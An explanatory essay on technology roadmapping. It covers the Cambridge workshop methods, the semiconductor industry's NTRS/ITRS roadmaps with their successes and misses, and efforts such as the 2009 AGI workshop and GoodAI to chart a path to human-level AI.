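# Semiconductor technology roadmapping as a model for charting AI capabilities

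## What a technology roadmap is and how the Cambridge methods build one

A technology roadmap is a time-based chart that links goals to the products, technologies and research needed to reach them. Companies draw roadmaps to decide what to develop and when, and sometimes a whole industry draws one together. In the best-known example, chipmakers published shared roadmaps from 1992 that set out what chips should achieve up to 15 years ahead and which technical problems stood in the way. Researchers have since asked whether AI could have a similar dated chart of coming capabilities that laboratories, funders and governments could plan around.

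Robert Phaal, an engineer, has studied technology roadmapping at the University of Cambridge since 1997. In *Roadmapping for strategy and innovation* (2020), he notes that the "roadmap for peace in the Middle East" made the term popular and that many so-called roadmaps now have little to do with the original technique.

### Roadmap, forecast, plan or scenario

*Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia and Bray, 1997), a guide for the US research centre Sandia National Laboratories, gives the example of an imaginary energy-efficient car with a target of 80 miles per gallon by 2005 and an intermediate target of 60 miles per gallon by 2000.

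The same line could be a forecast. An analyst would look at past gains in fuel economy, judge that 80 miles per gallon is likely, and turn out right or wrong in 2005. The line could also be part of a scenario, a story about one way things might go, in which an oil shock cuts supply, fuel gets expensive and drivers want cars that burn less of it. Another scenario in the same set could have a huge oil find and drivers who care little about fuel economy. *Scenarios and roadmapping*, by Ringland, Ilevbare and colleagues, stresses that scenarios are "not predictions"; a set of them marks out the range of what could happen. In a project plan, 80 miles per gallon would be a target with a deadline, engineers, tasks and a budget.

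On a roadmap, 80 is a target, and the people drawing the chart work backwards from it. To reach it, the engine controller may have to adjust the engine every few milliseconds, which requires a processor of a certain speed by a certain date. If several kinds of processor might meet that requirement, the chart shows a timeline for each and a date on which the team will drop the less promising ones.

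A roadmap contains forecasts, since somebody has to estimate when each candidate will be ready. Garcia and Bray also use scenarios when the needs are uncertain, and they leave the scheduling of tasks to project management. Unlike a forecast, a roadmap expresses intent. *Roadmapping Roadmapping* (Phaal, Chaskel and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition of a roadmap as "a structured visual chronology of strategic intent". If cars reach only 70 miles per gallon in 2005, a forecaster who predicted more was wrong, but people who set the same figure as a roadmap target may have been right about what was possible and never found the money. A missed target is therefore weaker evidence of bad foresight than a missed forecast. Hitting a target is also weaker evidence of good foresight than a correct forecast, because people were trying to hit it.

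Garcia and Bray also describe an "emerging technology roadmap", which follows a single technology, forecasts how it will develop and compares a company's position with its competitors'. Its makers assume that uses will turn up as the technology matures. Garcia and Bray set this kind of roadmap aside because it isn't tied to a product that somebody needs. A chart of AI capabilities would seem to resemble it more than the car roadmap.

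### The layered chart

The usual history of roadmapping starts at Motorola in the 1970s, where managers wanted to match expensive technology programmes to the products they hoped to sell. The first roadmap the company published, in 1987, covered car radios over the following ten years. Kerr and Phaal, in *Technology roadmapping*, list eight parts to a Motorola product roadmap, including a technology forecast, a patent portfolio and a "minority report", which let ideas that lacked consensus or a persuasive advocate reach senior management. Kerr and Phaal also think the usual history starts too late. NASA, Boeing, General Electric, Lockheed and the US Air Force, among others, were roadmapping earlier but got no credit in the academic literature.

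The layout most practitioners would recognise today grew out of one that Philips published in 1997. Time runs across the page, and Phaal and Muller (2009), in *An architectural framework for roadmapping*, recommend dividing it into five bands: the past and present, about one year ahead, about three years, about ten years, and a long-term vision. They have seen horizons as short as two years in software and as long as a century in energy. They consider the one-year band the most important because it turns into budgets and commitments, and they see the other bands as useful only for agreeing on what to do next.

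The layers of a roadmap run down the page, with markets and other drivers (why act) at the top, products and services (what to make) in the middle, and technologies and resources (how to make it) at the bottom. The blank workshop template in *Roadmapping template for strategic technology and innovation management* (Phaal, 2017) puts resources in a separate fourth row.

Links between items show what depends on what. Suppose a van maker expects a large city to ban diesel deliveries in five years. The ban goes in the top layer, and an electric van, due a year earlier, goes in the middle. The van depends on a battery with enough range, which goes in the bottom layer a year before the van. The battery depends on a research partnership that the firm has to sign now. Following the links from top right to bottom left shows what the market requires, or "market pull". Following them the other way shows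 what the firm could sell using a technology such as the battery, or "technology push".

Plenty of roadmaps look nothing like this. Phaal, Farrukh and Probert (2001), in *Characterisation of technology roadmaps*, sorted them by purpose and by format, with eight kinds of each:

| Purpose | Format |
|---|---|
| Product planning | Multiple layers |
| Service or capability planning | Bars |
| Strategic planning | Tables |
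| Long-range planning | Graphs |
| Knowledge asset planning | Pictures |
| Programme planning | Flow charts |
| Process planning | Single layer |
| Integration planning | Text |

The items in each row do not correspond to each other. For example, a long-range roadmap can be a table, which is roughly what the chipmakers produced. In *Visualising strategy*, Phaal, Farrukh and Probert (2009) returned to the question of form with a much larger sample. They collected more than 900 public roadmap documents and extracted over 400 graphics from them.

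### Garcia and Bray's three phases

A chart is only the output, and practitioners tend to say that the work of making it is worth more. Garcia and Bray divide that work into three phases. The first is preparation. The organisers check that people actually feel a need for a roadmap and that the right groups will take part, find a sponsor among those who will have to carry out the result, and fix the scope. In the second phase, working groups of experts draw the roadmap in seven steps:

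1. Agree on the product, here an energy-efficient car.
2. Set the critical requirements and targets, such as mileage, safety and cost.
3. Name the technology areas that could help: materials, engine controls, sensors, simulation.
4. Turn the requirements into technical variables with targets of their own, such as vehicle weight.
5. List the alternatives that might meet those targets, each with a time line.
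6. Recommend which alternatives to pursue.
7. Write the report, including the "show-stoppers" that would sink the whole thing.

Step six is difficult. Garcia and Bray point out that doubling a technology's performance may add little to the finished product if something else limits the product. A technology that misses today's targets may also be the only one that can meet later ones. In the third phase, a much larger group criticises the draft, the participants write an implementation plan, and someone keeps the roadmap up to date.

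### T-Plan, workshop by workshop

Cambridge's Institute for Manufacturing (IfM) turned roadmapping into two procedures that a busy company could complete. One of them, T-Plan, covers a single product or product family. According to IfM's *Technology roadmapping* page, it takes four workshops and 8 to 12 people from across the organisation, such as engineers and marketing staff.

In the market workshop, the group lists the outside pressures and internal business aims that bear on the product and ranks them for the main customer segments to produce a set of weighted drivers. In the product workshop, participants propose features and rank them by how strongly each one serves the drivers. In the technology workshop, they propose and rank technical solutions that could deliver those features. Each of these three workshops also produces a list of gaps in the group's knowledge, which may be the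 most useful output. In the last workshop, the group puts the results on a timeline, links the layers and agrees on actions.

The ranking relies on linking grids. T-Plan first links drivers to features and then features to technologies, but a single grid is enough to see the mechanism. All the numbers below are invented. The van maker has two market needs, longer range with a weight of 6 and lower price with a weight of 4, and scores three technologies from 0 to 10 on how much each would help. A technology's priority is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight of the need:

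priority = (range weight × range score) + (price weight × price score)

| Technology | Range score | Price score | Priority, price weight 4 | Priority, price weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New battery chemistry | 9 | 1 | 54 + 4 = 58 | 54 + 5 = 59 |
| Lighter body panels | 5 | 6 | 30 + 24 = 54 | 30 + 30 = 60 |
| Cheaper motor | 2 | 8 | 12 + 32 = 44 | 12 + 40 = 52 |

With the first set of weights, the battery scores higher. Raising the weight on price by one point puts the panels ahead, though nothing about the technologies has changed. The scores are equal at a price weight of 4.8, where 54 + *w* equals 30 + 6*w*. A group debating whether price deserves a 4 or a 5 is therefore deciding where the research money goes. The grid makes that visible, but it doesn't show which weight is correct.

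Early results were decent but limited. In *Technology management*, Farrukh, Phaal and Probert report six applications in five companies, from a software firm with fewer than 100 staff to a postal business with more than 20,000. Participants and facilitators rated the last four applications on a five-point scale at the end of the fourth workshop. Scores ranged from 3.4 to 4.1 for usefulness and from 2.9 to 4.2 for usability, with the lowest on both coming from a maker of security systems.

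### S-Plan

S-Plan has a wider scope, covering a business unit, a whole company, or sometimes a sector or a government policy. IfM's *Strategic roadmapping* page describes a typical workshop as one day with 15 to 25 people. The participants begin with a "strategic landscape", a large wall chart on which they post everything they think matters across the field, and pick out the items worth pursuing. They then look at those items more closely. Next, small groups each take one topic and draw a roadmap for it, showing the present situation, the goal, a route between them, and the main risks and decision points. Finally, the groups present their topics and everyone agrees which to take forward.

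Dannemand Andersen, Bevolo and Ilevbare (2023), in *Technology Foresight for Public Funding of Innovation*, add to the one-day agenda the design work beforehand and the report, implementation plan and progress review afterwards. They also describe a 2009 British rail roadmap, built on S-Plan, that involved about 150 people. The participants prioritised 50 possible applications against goals such as doubling capacity and cutting carbon, then checked each one against four scenarios for the industry's future. Fifteen looked useful across several scenarios and became research projects. This is a sensible way to use scenarios because the participants didn't have to guess which future would arrive.

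### Uncertainty, upkeep and rigour

Most roadmaps show less uncertainty than that. Phaal and Muller concede that a finished chart typically shows one preferred route, which makes the future look more settled than anyone believes. They recommend scenarios and sensitivity analysis (changing an assumption to see how the results change, as with the price weight above). Phaal and colleagues also warn that consensus carries a risk of groupthink, and suggest bringing in outside views or copying Motorola's minority report.

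Dannemand Andersen and colleagues note that a roadmap becomes outdated as its assumptions fail, so the arrangements for updating it matter about as much as the first draft. Many companies never get as far as updating one. Phaal and colleagues call roadmapping "notoriously challenging" to sustain across an organisation, and they propose that companies draw up a roadmap for their own use of roadmapping, using a template for a 90-minute workshop. They admit that this recursion confuses people. They tried the template six times and collected scores in three of the trials, from 64 participants. Average scores for overall utility were between 3.6 and 3.8 out of 5, slightly below the 4 or so they consider a good target, and they claim no statistical significance. In the largest trial, held during a merger, every comment on clarity of scope and purpose was negative.

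Their longer case study, of the manufacturer Star Rapid, shows how much effort it takes to keep roadmapping going. The chief executive set aside about eight hours a week for eight months to establish it. The company later paused roadmapping for two years and restarted in 2021. The praise in the case study deserves less weight because one of the paper's authors held a leadership role at the company.

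Phaal's group is fairly open about the method's limited rigour. Phaal and Muller found "little underpinning theory" behind the many approaches in use, and Dannemand Andersen and colleagues say the framework has little analytical power without other tools, such as linking grids. The grid's arithmetic is sound, but its inputs are still opinions. Phaal and Muller also say that the visual side is one of the main reasons people like the method, but that the quality of published visuals varies. Kerr and Phaal quote BP staff who valued the maps partly because they helped justify research spending to managers with little grasp of the technical arguments, though a good visual would also help justify spending on a bad research programme.

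The defence is that the main purpose of a roadmap is to get people who rarely talk to agree on what to do. Phaal describes a packaging company whose central laboratory kept inventing things that the business units never used. After a series of S-Plan workshops, the company moved research money towards what the units needed. This benefit is plausible and doesn't depend on predictions, but the evidence for it is thin. Workshop scores record whether people liked the process, and Phaal and colleagues still list comparisons with other methods and long-term studies of companies as future work. Agreement in a workshop is also weak evidence of when a technology will arrive, which is what Ross Gruetzemacher wanted to know when he drew on Phaal's work to assess roadmaps for AI.

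### One firm or a whole industry

The Cambridge methods mainly serve firms, though the railway case shows that S-Plan can also be used for a sector. A roadmap for a whole industry is different because rivals drawing one up together have to publish at least some of their thinking and nobody can make them act on it, whereas a company can keep its roadmap secret and order its staff to follow it.

Garcia and Bray expect the preparation alone to take six months or more, partly because many US companies did not know how to collaborate and partly because the participants have to find a level of the technology at which their needs overlap. Chipmakers found that overlap in manufacturing, where they could cooperate because they competed on chip designs. Phaal cites a Dutch government study of 78 roadmaps that each spanned several companies, which found that such efforts go better where an industry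 association already exists, the participants feel some urgency, and the industry owns the project from the start. T-Plan needs a dozen people at most, whereas Dannemand Andersen and colleagues report that the 2003 edition of the semiconductor roadmap took more than 900 experts.

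## How the semiconductor roadmap worked and where it missed

### Moore's law and the supplier problem

The chipmakers built their roadmap on Moore's law, which was already 27 years old and describes a trend in the industry, not a law of physics. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, plotted the number of components on a chip and saw that it was doubling every year. He extended the line ten years, from about 60 components to about 64,000, to argue that chips would make electronics cheap. He recalled in *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 Scientific American interview, that he had no real feeling for how precise the line was, but it held up well. In 1975 he revised the rate to a doubling every two years.

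No chipmaker could keep this going alone. A chip factory needs lithography machines (which print circuit patterns with light), masks (the stencils for the patterns), a light-sensitive coating to take the print, and instruments to measure the result. It buys much of this from other companies. A machine that prints finer lines is of little use until the coating can hold them. According to the ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2005), suppliers have to deliver trial versions of new tools and materials two to three years before the first production. They therefore have to pay for development even earlier, based on a guess about what their customers will need, and a shared list of dates makes that guess much safer.

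### From a Texas workshop to an international roadmap

*International Technology Roadmaps* is an insiders' history by Spencer and Seidel, who worked at SEMATECH, a research consortium of US chipmakers that held its first roadmap workshops in 1987. In 1991 nearly 100 people from industry, universities and government drew up a more ambitious plan, MicroTech 2000, for making a one-gigabit memory chip with features of 120 nanometres (billionths of a metre) by 2000. That was about one generation ahead of existing forecasts. Chipmakers generally believed they could speed up the technology but questioned whether doing so was worth the money.

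The Semiconductor Industry Association then asked for something broader. Moore chaired a three-day workshop in Irving, Texas, in November 1992, where about 200 people in 11 working groups set out what the next five generations of chips would need, up to 2007. Each group had circulated a draft beforehand. The groups alternated between separate and joint sessions because the lithography people, for instance, couldn't settle their numbers without the wiring people. They also budgeted the cost of processing a wafer (the silicon disc on which chips are made), allotting 35 percent to lithography. The result became the first National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, or NTRS.

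For the 1994 edition, the organisers assumed that Moore's law would hold for another 15 years. Many experts doubted it, but nobody could agree on a slower rate, so the roadmap used Moore's law, and the working groups asked what would have to happen for it to stay true.

By then the industry was too international for a purely American document. In 1998 the US association invited its counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, and the NTRS became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS).

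### How to read the tables

The 2005 edition had 1,288 contributing experts. Just over half came from chipmakers, a fifth from equipment and materials suppliers, and a fifth from universities, consortia and research institutes. Eleven working groups covered the stages of making a chip, from design to packaging, and four covered matters that affect every stage, such as measurement and safety. The groups met in Munich, San Francisco and Seoul. They published a full edition in odd-numbered years and corrected the tables in even-numbered years.

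Most of the content was in those tables, which had a row for each technical requirement and a column for each year up to 2020. Here are three cells from the 2005 ITRS:

| Year of production | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM half-pitch (nanometres) | 65 | 45 | 32 |

DRAM is the working memory in a computer. Half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines on the chip, so the middle cell describes memory chips whose lines repeat every 90 nanometres. The "production" date was the point at which one company had started manufacturing and a second followed within three months.

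Each number is about 0.7 times the one before it. A component shrunk to 0.7 of its length and 0.7 of its width takes up 0.49 of the area, so each step roughly doubles the number of components that fit on the same piece of silicon. Going from 65 to 32 nanometres takes two steps and gives roughly four times the density. The steps in this row are three years apart, so the working groups were planning for a slower pace than Moore's two-year doubling.

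The colour of a cell showed whether anyone knew how to reach its value. White meant manufacturers had a solution and were optimising it. Yellow meant they knew of one but still had to develop it, and a separate marking covered temporary workarounds. Red meant no one knew a solution suitable for manufacturing, and participants called the red region the "red brick wall".

The ITRS insisted that red numbers were warnings, not targets, and complained that readers kept treating them as scheduled progress. A red cell could mean either that the experts expected to reach the value eventually, perhaps late, or that they expected never to reach it, because a workaround would make it irrelevant or because progress would stop. The colour didn't tell the reader which. Even so, the colour coding showed the experts' uncertainty much more clearly than the single preferred route that Phaal and Muller found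 on most finished roadmaps.

### A self-fulfilling prophecy, up to a point

Moore told Scientific American that his law had in one respect become "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Companies knew they had to keep pace with it to remain competitive, so they put in the effort. A published roadmap strengthens this effect. When the roadmap sets a half-pitch and a date, a lithography supplier builds a machine to meet them. Chipmakers plan to buy the machine because they expect their rivals to, which gives the supplier a market for it.

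Research funding followed the same dates. Spencer and Seidel report that SEMATECH organised its programmes around the roadmap's technologies and that the US government used the document to help set funding priorities. *Scaling Moore's Wall* (Khan 2017), a doctoral dissertation on the industry's institutions, adds that the main industry funder of university research rearranged its programme to match the chapters of the 1994 edition. The drawback, in Khan's account, was that academics moved towards the industry's most pressing short-term problems.

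The industry miniaturized faster than its own roadmap projected. The 1994 table put 130 nanometres in 2004 and 100 nanometres in 2007. By the ITRS's later count, memory makers were producing at 90 nanometres in 2004, more than three years ahead. The two editions define the measure slightly differently, but not enough to explain the gap. Moore thought each company assumed its competitors would keep pace with the curve and tried to get ahead of it. If that is right, publishing a date gave every company a reason to beat it.

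It is hard to judge how much of the progress was due to the roadmap. Moore's law had held for more than a quarter of a century before 1992, so the roadmap didn't create the trend. It probably helped to keep the trend going once each step cost more and involved more companies, but we can't observe how the 1990s would have gone without it.

The roadmap also served Intel. The historian Christophe Lécuyer argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) that Moore used his law to drive innovation, sell chips and outcompete other firms. Intel could stay on the curve only if other companies developed the materials and equipment, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law across the industry and set up the national and international roadmaps. But when Schlender asked Moore in *How Intel Took Moore's Law from Idea To Ideology* (2002) whether Intel had set out to live up to the law, Moore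 said it wasn't the driving force in the beginning. Both accounts could be true if Intel adopted the law as a strategy later.

Intel's rivals benefited as well. Moore called his curve "the best thing I ever did to the Japanese semiconductor industry", because it showed Japanese firms where memory chips were going and they became formidable competitors. Intel seems to have found it worthwhile to publish its direction for its suppliers, even though its competitors could use it too.

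### A success: new materials for the transistor

A transistor is a switch. A voltage on one part, the gate, turns a current on or off in the silicon underneath. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the silicon, and it had to get thinner as transistors shrank. Gargini (2014), in *Lessons from Building a Global Technological Roadmap at the Innovation Frontier*, recalls that by 1995 engineers could see that this layer was on course to be 0.3 nanometres thick by 2005, a single layer of molecules. Electrons leak through an insulator well before it gets that thin.

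The 1998 ITRS called for replacing every element of the transistor except the silicon wafer. A new programme of university research centres took up the problem and passed its results to SEMATECH and IMEC, a Belgian research centre. Leading companies had new transistors in their laboratories by 2003 and in manufacturing by 2007. These used a metal gate and a "high-k" insulator, which can be thicker than the old insulator while giving the gate the same control over the current.

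Gargini chaired the ITRS, so he has reason to be generous to it. But the account by Khan, who is more sceptical of the industry's institutions, is compatible with his. In 1999 an Intel researcher listed electrons leaking through the gate insulator as one of three roadblocks with "no known solutions", and chipmakers then got past it with new materials and, later, fin-shaped transistors. They would surely have noticed the leakage without a roadmap, but the roadmap gave them early warning of when the problem would arrive, which mattered because the solution took about ten years to reach the factory.

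### A miss: insulation between the wires

The wires that connect transistors need the opposite kind of insulator. A signal's delay along a wire grows with the wire's resistance multiplied by its capacitance, the charge it stores against its neighbours. Capacitance is proportional to the insulator's dielectric constant, or *k*. Silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator, has a *k* of about 4, and air about 1. Replacing silicon dioxide with a material whose *k* is 2 would halve the capacitance and, with the same wire, halve the delay.

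The 1994 NTRS projected that *k* would fall quickly, to 2.9 in 1998, 2.3 in 2001 and between 2 and 1 in 2007, according to University of Texas at Austin slides that reproduce its values. A value near 1 would have meant insulating the wires with almost nothing but air.

The next few editions moved the dates back. Monnig (2003), in *Interconnects, an Overview and Critical Review*, calls this roadmap "creep" and lists the year in which each edition expected two values of *k*. The chip company LSI Logic (2002) compared the same editions by chip generation. The table combines the two with what happened:

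| Edition | *k* of about 2.5 | *k* of about 2.0 | *k* at 180 nm | *k* at 90 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2000 | about 2003 | 2.5–3.0 | 1.5–2.0 |
| 1999 | early 2004 | 2006 | 3.5–4.0 | 1.6–2.2 |
| 2001 | early 2006 | about 2012 | 3.5–4.0 | 2.6–3.1 |
| Actual | expected in 2012 | not in general use by 2013 | 3.7 | 2.7–3.0 |

In the four years between the 1997 and 2001 editions, the projected date for reaching a *k* of 2.0 slipped by nine years. The actual values in the last two columns, from the ITRS's *Interconnect Summary* (2013), make the outcome look slightly better than it was because they describe only the insulating material. The projections are for the whole stack of layers between the wires, which usually has a higher *k*.

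The trouble was mostly mechanical. To get *k* much below 2.5, manufacturers have to fill the material with tiny pores. Porous insulators are soft, stick badly to silicon and metal, and crack or degrade during the later steps of making the chip (Baklanov, Adelmann and colleagues, *Advanced Interconnects*, 2014). A NASA report from the period lists three postponements of the targets. When an edition of the roadmap left them unchanged, the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest reported it as the first time in ten years. By 2013 the ITRS had given up on further large gains from porous materials, calling this "the end of materials solutions", and turned to air gaps between the wires.

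The experts underestimated how hard it would be to manufacture chips with a promising new material. Companies wanted better insulators and spent two decades on them, so lack of effort doesn't explain the miss. The red cells don't fully excuse it either, since the 1997 edition placed a *k* of 2.5 only three years away. The same part of the roadmap also called for a better conductor, and the industry did well on that, with copper replacing aluminium in chips from 1998.

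The ITRS notes that developing and integrating a new insulator takes about the same time however fast the rest of the industry is moving. When competition led chipmakers to shorten their product cycle from three years to two, each new insulator therefore arrived a generation later than planned.

### Another miss: clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second. The roadmap's projections for it were wrong in both directions:

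| Edition | Projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 0.75 GHz in 2004 | The 2003 edition already started from 2.98 GHz |
| 2003 | 53.2 GHz in 2018 | Growth levelled off in the mid-2000s |
| 2005 | 17.7 GHz in 2011 | A leading four-core chip ran at just over 3.6 GHz |

The last actual figure comes from a slide marked 2011 in a presentation by Baklanov (2017). The 2005 projection for 2011 was almost five times too high, and the projections in the same row reached 73 GHz for 2020.

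The 2005 working groups had calculated these numbers from the speed of a single transistor. They assumed that a signal passes through at most 12 simple switching circuits in each clock step, and that the delay in a transistor falls by 14.7 percent a year. Frequency then grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.147) = 1.172, or 17.2 percent a year. This calculation gives the speed that the transistors would allow, but a chip's speed is also limited by how quickly it can get rid of heat.

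The problem is visible in the edition's own tables. The power that a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency. Between 2008 and 2020, frequency was supposed to rise 6.7 times while the supply voltage fell from 1.0 to 0.7 volts:

change in power = 0.7² × 6.7 ≈ 3.3

The power limit for a high-performance processor stayed at 198 watts throughout. To meet it, designers would have had to cut switched capacitance by about 70 percent while the number of transistors per chip kept growing.

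Khan recounts that in mid-2004 Intel cancelled planned upgrades to its single-core desktop processors and moved towards chips with several cores, which do more work at the same clock speed if programmers can split the task. The ITRS published its 73 GHz figure the following year, extending a trend that a leading chipmaker had already abandoned. This was a worse failure than the one with insulators, where the experts at least corrected themselves every couple of years.

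### Why the ITRS ended

The ITRS ran until 2015, but well before then, the industry's progress could no longer be described as the shrinking of a single feature. For years, participants had measured progress by the half-pitch of memory chips, which they called the "technology node". The 2005 edition dropped the term because processors and flash memory were now advancing at their own pace. Shrinking also stopped bringing automatic gains in speed and power, so each generation needed new materials or structures as well.

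Each generation also cost more. Khan cites figures showing that the number of companies with factories at the leading edge fell from 29 in 2001 to 8 in 2015, and equipment suppliers also consolidated. A public roadmap is most useful when dozens of chipmakers and suppliers have to coordinate. With eight chipmakers left at the leading edge, each could probably settle its plans privately with the few important suppliers more easily, and had less reason to share them.

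Demand had changed as well. Personal computer makers had wanted faster processors and more memory, which were easy to set out in the roadmap's tables. By the mid-2000s phones were the fastest-growing market, and the companies that designed the whole device took most of the profit. They needed radios, sensors and long battery life as well as denser chips. The ITRS organisers responded by regrouping into seven teams under the name ITRS 2.0, covering topics such as system integration and wireless connectivity.

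In May 2016 the work moved to the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, and became the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS). The IRDS keeps the 15-year horizon but starts from applications such as cloud computing and works down to the chips. Its organisers describe it as "a set of predictions", while the ITRS had described itself as not so much a forecast as a guide to where research should focus. The ITRS had revised its tables every year, but in May 2026 the IRDS website still listed the 2023 update as current and the 2024 edition as forthcoming. An out-of-date website doesn't prove that the work has stopped.

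### What a shared roadmap needs

This record suggests that participants in a roadmap first need a measure they all accept and can break down into separate jobs. Half-pitch worked because, once everyone agreed on 45 nanometres in 2010, the people responsible for masks, coatings and measuring instruments could each work out what they had to deliver. When products stopped following the same measure, the participants had less to agree on.

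They also need good reason to think that the next step resembles the last one. Engineers had shrunk chips by a factor of 0.7 many times before anyone put that factor in a table of targets. They had no such experience with porous insulators, and setting a target date couldn't make up for that. The new transistor is a partial exception. Nobody knew the solution in 1998, but the experts knew exactly what would fail and roughly when.

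The companies have to depend on each other, and there must be too many of them for private deals to be enough. They must also be willing to share what they know about the common problem while competing on something else, as the chipmakers did when they shared manufacturing knowledge and competed on chip design. Someone also has to pay for research on the gaps. The red cells were valuable largely because SEMATECH and the university programmes could act on them.

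Finally, the participants have to keep revising the roadmap and be willing to abandon a trend. Frequent revision made the insulator targets steadily more realistic, so a supplier who planned from the 2001 edition was much better off than one who still used the 1997 edition. But revision didn't improve the clock speed targets as long as the working groups kept recalculating the same trend.

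## Attempts to draw a roadmap to human-level AI

Researchers who want a roadmap to human-level AI don't agree on what they are trying to build or how to measure it, whereas the chipmakers who met in Texas in 1992 already agreed on both. Human-level AI means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and many of these researchers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

### The 2009 workshop

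In October 2009 a small group met at the University of Tennessee to lay out milestones between the AI of the day and human-level AI. Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019) report in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* that 13 experts took part, all chosen by the organisers because human-level AI was their main research subject.

In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) write that a technology roadmap usually runs from a known starting point to a desired result, and that they began with neither. For the end point, they borrowed a test from Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, under which a human-level system could learn to do most of the jobs that people do for pay. The starting point was harder to choose because each approach to AGI assumed a different one. They settled on the development of a child from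 birth to adulthood.

Adams and colleagues charted the path to human-level intelligence on a grid. The vertical axis has four stages from the psychologist Jean Piaget: sensing and moving (up to age 2), forming mental images and using language (2 to 6), basic logic and arithmetic (6 to adolescence), and reasoning about hypothetical events. The horizontal axis comes from Lev Vygotsky, who stressed the social side of learning. It runs from turning speech into silent thought, through learning with a teacher's help, to using cultural tools such as books and calculators. Full human-level intelligence is in the top right corner. The horizontal axis is questionable because they introduce Vygotsky's three ideas as concepts and then treat them as stages.

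The participants placed seven scenarios on this grid. Adams and colleagues describe six in detail, and Gruetzemacher and Paradice count Nilsson's test as the seventh.

| Scenario | What the system has to do | Level of development |
|---|---|---|
| General video-game learning | Learn many games, including ones its developers have never seen, from picture, sound and controller | All levels |
| Preschool learning | Play, build and talk roughly as a young child does, as a robot or in a virtual world | Lower middle |
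| Story or scene comprehension | Watch a film and retell it in words, or the reverse | Lower middle to high |
| Reading comprehension | Work through the school reading curriculum and pass the children's tests | Middle to high |
| School learning | Join a real high school class as an on-screen character and keep up | Middle to high, with more use of tools |
| Wozniak test | Enter a stranger's house as a robot, find the kitchen and make coffee | High |
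| Nilsson's test | Learn most paid jobs | Highest |

Adams and colleagues did not put the scenarios in a fixed order, because they concluded that any order would favour one camp when they needed all of them to cooperate. Researchers who worked on robots or deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) often wanted to start with perception and movement, while those who worked on logic wanted to start with language and inference. Teams could also skip unsolved problems, for example by having a hidden person do the seeing for the system. Gruetzemacher and Paradice give a blunter account, based on later books by Ben Goertzel, one of the organisers. They write that participants tended to argue for roadmaps that matched their own research and could agree on very little. The organisers ended up comparing human-level AI to a mountain with many paths to the top, where it is hard to tell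 which is easiest.

The result is more accurately called a "landscape", the word in the paper's title. It isn't a technology roadmap in the sense used for chips, because it has no time axis and doesn't commit anyone to doing anything.

Adams and colleagues suggested a rough way to measure progress. They listed 14 areas of competence, such as memory, planning and social interaction, each with its own tasks. In their view, a system that did well in half of the areas, across several scenarios, would represent very substantial progress, and one that did well in 90 percent would be "almost there". They recognised that someone could meet these thresholds by bundling together a separate narrow program for each task, so they preferred broad families of tasks and included many tasks that test learning itself. They also admitted that they had no precise measure of progress towards AGI.

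### Which milestones AI has passed

A decade after the workshop, Gruetzemacher and Paradice estimated that progress in games called 43.75 percent of the map into question, and that language models arguably raised the total above 50 percent. The first figure is exactly seven sixteenths, so they presumably counted squares on the chart. Area on a chart is a poor measure of difficulty, and they warn that treating the numbers as realistic indicators of progress would be extreme, but so would ignoring them.

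The claim about games is generous. One system they cite, AlphaStar, mastered StarCraft II, whereas the 2009 scenario requires a system that can learn games its developers have never seen. Their estimate for language is now too cautious. In 2019 they could cite models capable of elementary reading comprehension. Chatbots that answer questions about school and university texts are now everyday products, so AI seems to have passed the reading milestone and the academic part of the school one. The school scenario also tests how the system gets on with its classmates, and the Wozniak test requires a robot that can handle an unfamiliar kitchen, so better language models don't show that AI can do either.

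Language models also undermine the grid. A child spends about two years learning to see, reach and walk before the stage at which Piaget placed language. The language models of 2019 could read and write without having done any of this. Researchers following a 2009 roadmap that fixed the child's order would have worked on the wrong things first, or at least on things that turned out not to be necessary for reading. Adams and colleagues were right to leave the order open, even though it meant they could not produce a roadmap.

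### GoodAI's ordered list of skills

A single company can decide the order of its research without persuading its rivals. Marek Rosa, who had founded a successful video game studio, put $10 million of his own money into GoodAI, a Prague company set up to build human-level AI. In a 2016 interview with AI Business, *Marek Rosa and GoodAI*, he says the company's research roadmap began "almost as a side project" and became the main focus of its first year.

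Rosa (2016), in *GoodAI Framework + R&D Roadmap Now Available for Public Review*, describes GoodAI's roadmap as an ordered list of skills that an AI would need to acquire to reach human level. Each skill is an open research problem that GoodAI or outsiders could work on. One part of the roadmap covers the architecture, or the abilities that engineers have to build in, and the other covers the curriculum, or what the system learns and in what order.

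Rosa and Feyereisl, in *Consolidating the Search for General AI*, explain how a milestone arises. A skill is the ability to complete a task, so a task that the system can't complete marks a research problem. If a system can't sort blocks by colour, for example, researchers might build colour sorting into the architecture, change the architecture so that the system can learn to sort, or change only the curriculum by teaching easier lessons first, such as telling two colours apart.

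Rosa and Feyereisl require later skills to reuse earlier ones, which they call gradual learning. By this standard even chess remains an open problem, because a program that plays well but learned the game in isolation hasn't shown that it can build on earlier learning. This requirement is stricter than the 2009 group's and addresses the loophole of bundling narrow programs together.

The order of the skills had weak support. Rosa told AI Business that each skill depends on all the preceding ones, but Rosa and Feyereisl call the lists only "partially ordered", so some skills could come in either order. They also say that judging how difficult tasks are and deciding their order are central problems for any curriculum-based approach. GoodAI had therefore published an ordered list while its researchers were still working out how to order skills. Unlike the chipmakers, they had no earlier steps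 of the same kind to go by. None of these accounts gives a date for any skill.

### The AI Roadmap Institute

Rosa also wanted to compare other people's roadmaps. His team introduced the AI Roadmap Institute in December 2016 at NIPS, a large machine learning conference. Rosa and Feyereisl planned for it to translate the roadmaps of different research groups into common terms, show where they branched and converged, and point out stages nobody was working on. GoodAI's *AI Roadmap Institute* page sorts roadmaps into two categories: those about how to reach general AI, and those about how to keep humanity safe and what happens afterwards.

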